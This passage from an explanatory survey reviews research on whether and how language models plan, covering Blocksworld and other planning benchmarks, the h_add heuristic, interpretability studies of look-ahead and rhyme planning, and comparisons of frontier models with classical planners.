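| Domain and network | Familiar sizes: unaided / checked / checked, with states | Larger problems: unaided / checked / checked, with states |
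|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, PlanGPT | 56% / 56% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Blocksworld, SymTED | 100% / 100% / 100% | 7% / 13% / 0% |
| Gripper, PlanGPT | 0% / 44% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Gripper, SymTED | 67% / 100% / 100% | 0% / 15% / 79% |
| Visitall, PlanGPT | 5% / 67% / 41% | 0% / 2% / 0% |
| Visitall, SymTED | 87% / 99% / 100% | 0% / 15% / 64% |
| Logistics, PlanGPT | 7% / 44% / 19% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
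| Logistics, SymTED | 22% / 26% / 22% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

On problems of the sizes PlanGPT was trained on, checking that each action was applicable helped it a lot in three domains, so inapplicable actions must have caused many of its failures there. On larger problems the check made almost no difference, as the plans still didn't reach the goal even though every action was applicable.

SymTED's results in Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, suggest a different weakness, difficulty tracking the state. When the program supplied the current state, success on larger problems rose from 15% to 79%, so the network could often choose good actions. In Blocksworld, supplying the state reduced success from 13% to zero. One possible reason is that a network given each state as a new problem has no record of its last move and may undo it.

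SymTED differs from PlanGPT in architecture, training and size (16 million parameters versus 117 million). The extra loss terms mainly helped a sister network that estimates the distance to the goal, so SymTED's advantage may come more from its architecture.

### Estimating the distance to the goal

Planners use such distance estimates to decide which states to explore first. One classical estimate, h_add, ignores all delete effects. It gives each atom that is already true a value of 0. Any other atom's value is 1 plus the smallest sum of precondition values among the actions that add it. h_add is the sum of the goal atoms' values.

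In the three-block example, h_add assigns 1 to "the hand holds B" and 2 each to the goal atoms "B is on C" and "A is on B". The goal atoms sum to 4, which is the true distance. If the agent starts by stacking A on B, it achieves one of the two goal atoms, but the true distance rises to 6 because A has to come off again. If it starts by stacking B on C, the true distance falls to 2. h_add is 3 after stacking A on B and 2 after stacking B on C, so an agent that follows the lower estimate correctly stacks B on C first, even though the estimate of 3 is far too low.

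*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, from October 2026, tested how well h_add predicts the length of the shortest plan. Across three domains, its average rank correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.40 for a neural network designed for this purpose. The problems were easy, since the labels came from a search that stopped at 12 actions.

The same study shows that a problem can be hard for a language model for reasons that h_add doesn't measure. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, produced valid plans for 67.5% of 40 Blocksworld problems. This fell to 40% as the names of actions and predicates were gradually replaced with meaningless ones, although the shortest possible plans stayed the same length. The additional failures came from malformed or inapplicable actions, so the unfamiliar names made it harder for the model to apply the rules.

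### Working backwards through a tree

The clearest evidence that a transformer can look ahead internally comes from a simpler task. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer with six layers and one attention head per layer. It was given the edges of a tree in random order, the root, and a goal at the end of one branch, and had to write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of new 16-node trees.

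Take the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5 and 5→6, with node 6 as the goal. Nodes 2 and 3 are both legal next steps from node 1, so the network has to find out which branch contains the goal. It does this by working backwards:

1. In the first layer, the attention head copies the start of each edge to the position of its end. The position of "6" in the edge 5→6 then also contains "5". The network also copies the goal to the position where it will write its answer.
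2. In the second layer, the head looks up the edge that ends in 6 and fetches 5.
3. In the third layer, the head looks up the edge that ends in 5 and fetches 2.
4. In the fourth layer, the head fetches 1, which is the current node. The next step is therefore 2.

To test this account, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head only passes on that node, the replacement should not hurt performance. Performance stayed close to 100% for paths of up to five edges, the most that the five later layers can climb. For longer paths, the network also climbed from other nodes in parallel, stored these partial paths at other positions and merged them at the end. When this wasn't enough, it checked whether the current node's children were dead ends.

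This is causal evidence that the network computes a route before it writes the first step. But every node in a tree has only one parent, so working backwards never involves a choice. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) relies on this property to analyse one-layer transformers that write out the route from the goal to the root and then reverse it. In Blocksworld, by contrast, several actions can make the same atom true, as when unstacking any block from B clears B. The prompt also doesn't list the edges between states, so a planning model would have to derive them from the action rules as it went.

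### Future actions in Blocksworld

In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of look-ahead in Blocksworld. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B on shortest plans of up to six actions. The text gave each action's type, such as "pick-up", and the model had to name the block. The models completed 61% and 63% of the hardest plans, and the researchers analysed 400 successful cases.

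When a model chose a block, its attention heads drew mainly on the description of the goal and on recent steps. Probes on the middle and upper layers could predict some of the blocks the model would name in later steps, but they were less accurate for more distant steps. Men and colleagues conclude that the models encode a few short-term decisions in advance.

Some of these predictions require no planning. If the goal includes "gray on black" and the plan picks up the gray block, the next block named is usually black, and a probe could read this pairing from the goal. Each test problem also has only one shortest plan, so the starting state and the goal determine every later action. The causal experiment blocked attention to earlier steps, which shows how the model depends on its history but not whether it uses the future actions that the probes found.

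*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2026) found that models retain information about correct continuations that they don't go on to write. A planner would need this information to compare alternatives, but the paper's method measures statistical dependence, so it can't show that the models compare them.

### A causal definition of planning

A probe could predict the future output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, yet that model does no planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this example to argue for a stricter definition. On their account, a model plans internally only if it has a representation of a later word or idea that meets two conditions:

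- *Forward planning:* the representation causes the model to write that word or idea later.
- *Backward planning:* the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

For example, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". If a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a", that representation meets both conditions. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this representation need not involve backward planning.

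Hanna and Ameisen tested this on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest correctly wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". They also found that models planned, though only one word ahead, using internal features that represented the word after the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely, even in mid-sized models that usually got it wrong.

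The models did less well at rhyming couplets. When the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and amplifying those for another, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models therefore showed forward planning but no clear backward planning.

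The same definition would give a strict test for Blocksworld. Suppose block C lies under A, block D lies under B, and the goal requires moving C, so the plan must begin by moving A. If a researcher changes the model's representation of the later action "pick-up C" to "pick-up D", a model that plans in this sense should both start by moving B instead of A and later pick up D.

### Information that the model doesn't use

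Experiments with rhyme also show that a successful probe can be misleading. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break after the first line could predict the last word of the second line, about eight tokens later. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

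Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never did. Those models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line, which they could still attend to, rather than from the copy at the line break.

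The experiment used only five pairs of rhymes, so the 63% is a rough figure. Gemma-3-27B was the only model in this study that relied on the line break, but *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break also changes the rhyme in the older Gemma 2 9B, though not in Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller Gemma-2-2B seems to improvise its rhymes, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). Even the Gemma-3-27B result meets only the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, because the test measured the final rhyme and not whether the earlier words prepared for it.

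A planning prompt is like the couplet in this respect, because the goal stays visible throughout. If a future action can be decoded from a planner's activations, the model may have computed that information from the goal without ever using it.

### How well do current models plan?

Large language models can now plan, although a 2022 paper by Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues was titled "Large Language Models Still Can't Plan". *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Its Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. Each model received the formal rules and had one attempt to write a plan, without tools. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem. A separate program checked every plan. The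 table, from the 2026 version of the study, shows how many problems each system solved.

| System | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Stronger models than Gemini 3.1 Pro now exist, but nobody appears to have published their results on these problems.

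Recognising familiar domains doesn't seem to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on problems with random names. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names and never recognised the other four. In each group, it solved seven fewer problems than with the original names, falling from 104 to 97 in one and from 141 to 134 in the other.

Several of the valid plans were over 200 actions long, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. To write them, the models must have either tracked the relevant preconditions or followed a method that guarantees they hold. The scores can't show whether the models did this in their activations or in the text they wrote before answering.

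They also can't show that a model searched. In its written reasoning on Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table first, which needs careful bookkeeping but no search. Results across domains suggest that such methods matter, since the models did best where the same sequence of actions recurs. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners and tightens nuts, while the best planner solved 38. In Sokoban, where pushing a box into the wrong place can make the goal unreachable, Gemini solved 15 and the best planner solved 22.

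### Why do plans fail?

A plan can fail by breaking a rule or by missing the goal, and the number of solved problems doesn't show which happened. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) separated these failures for four older models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o, using 40 solvable and 10 unsolvable problems and six ways of prompting. The best combination of model and prompting method solved 77.5% of the solvable problems.

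Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of plans for solvable problems contained an inapplicable action, and only 2.5% to 9% were valid throughout but missed the goal. A plan with an inapplicable action might have missed the goal even without that error, so these figures don't show that choosing useful actions is easier than choosing valid ones. When asked for a plan directly, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrote valid action sequences for 45% of the problems but reached the goal in only 25%, so almost half of its valid sequences missed it.

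The same models did worse as agents that acted one step at a time. The best agent solved 40% of the problems, although it could have written a complete plan first and then carried it out. An inapplicable action ended the attempt. The agents could look up the current state at any time but did so before only 7% of their actions.

Having a model check its own work did not help either. When a second copy of the model reviewed each proposed action, 66% of attempts on solvable problems still ended with an inapplicable action, compared with 67% without the review. The reviewer also rejected so many proposals that 15% of attempts ran out of time. It had only the same history as the agent and could not look up the state, so it could make the same errors about the state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models' criticism of their own plans made the plans worse, while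 feedback from a reliable external checker improved them.

Newer models are much better at checking plans. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* that Qwen3.5-27B answered 93% of plan-validation questions correctly when it could reason first, but did poorly on other questions about the same kinds of domain.

### Two planning abilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave open models from three families 1,040 questions of eight types and asked whether a single planning ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. A model with two abilities fitted better. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

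p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where σ is the sigmoid function, θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the difficulty of the question for each. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the factors are 0.9 and 0.1, the model answers correctly only 9% of the time.

The researchers call the first ability operational reasoning. It covers applicable actions, the effects of actions and the validity of plans. The second, structural enumeration, covers which atoms and actions can ever become possible, and which atoms must become true on every route to the goal. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly changed the second. These are the scores of Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning:

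| Question type | Correct |
|---|---|
| Is the plan valid? | 93% |
| What state follows? | 76% |
| Which atoms can never become true? | 57% |
| Which atoms must every plan make true? | 54% |
| Which actions are applicable now? | 39% |
| Which actions can never become applicable? | 7% |

The question about applicable actions requires a complete list, and one omission makes the answer wrong, so the 39% score doesn't mean that the model usually misjudges preconditions. Averaged over models, accuracy on this type was more than 60 points higher when the question included possible answers. This type also scored as harder on the second ability than the question about necessary atoms, so the two abilities aren't cleanly separated.

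To locate the weakness, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a correct list of everything reachable. Its score on unreachable atoms rose from 57% to 70%. When the model instead had to write a program to compute the list, its score fell to 35%, mainly because the programs described the problem incorrectly.

Recognising that a problem is unsolvable requires the same kind of reasoning, since the model has to rule out every possible plan. The older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised only 9% of unsolvable problems. More than half of the correct answers outside the agent tests came from a single problem in which the robot could never pick up a ball, so the model could tell it was unsolvable by checking the preconditions of one kind of action. Finding a plan requires only one route to the goal, which may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro can compete with conventional planners even if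 large models share this weakness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues didn't test models that large.
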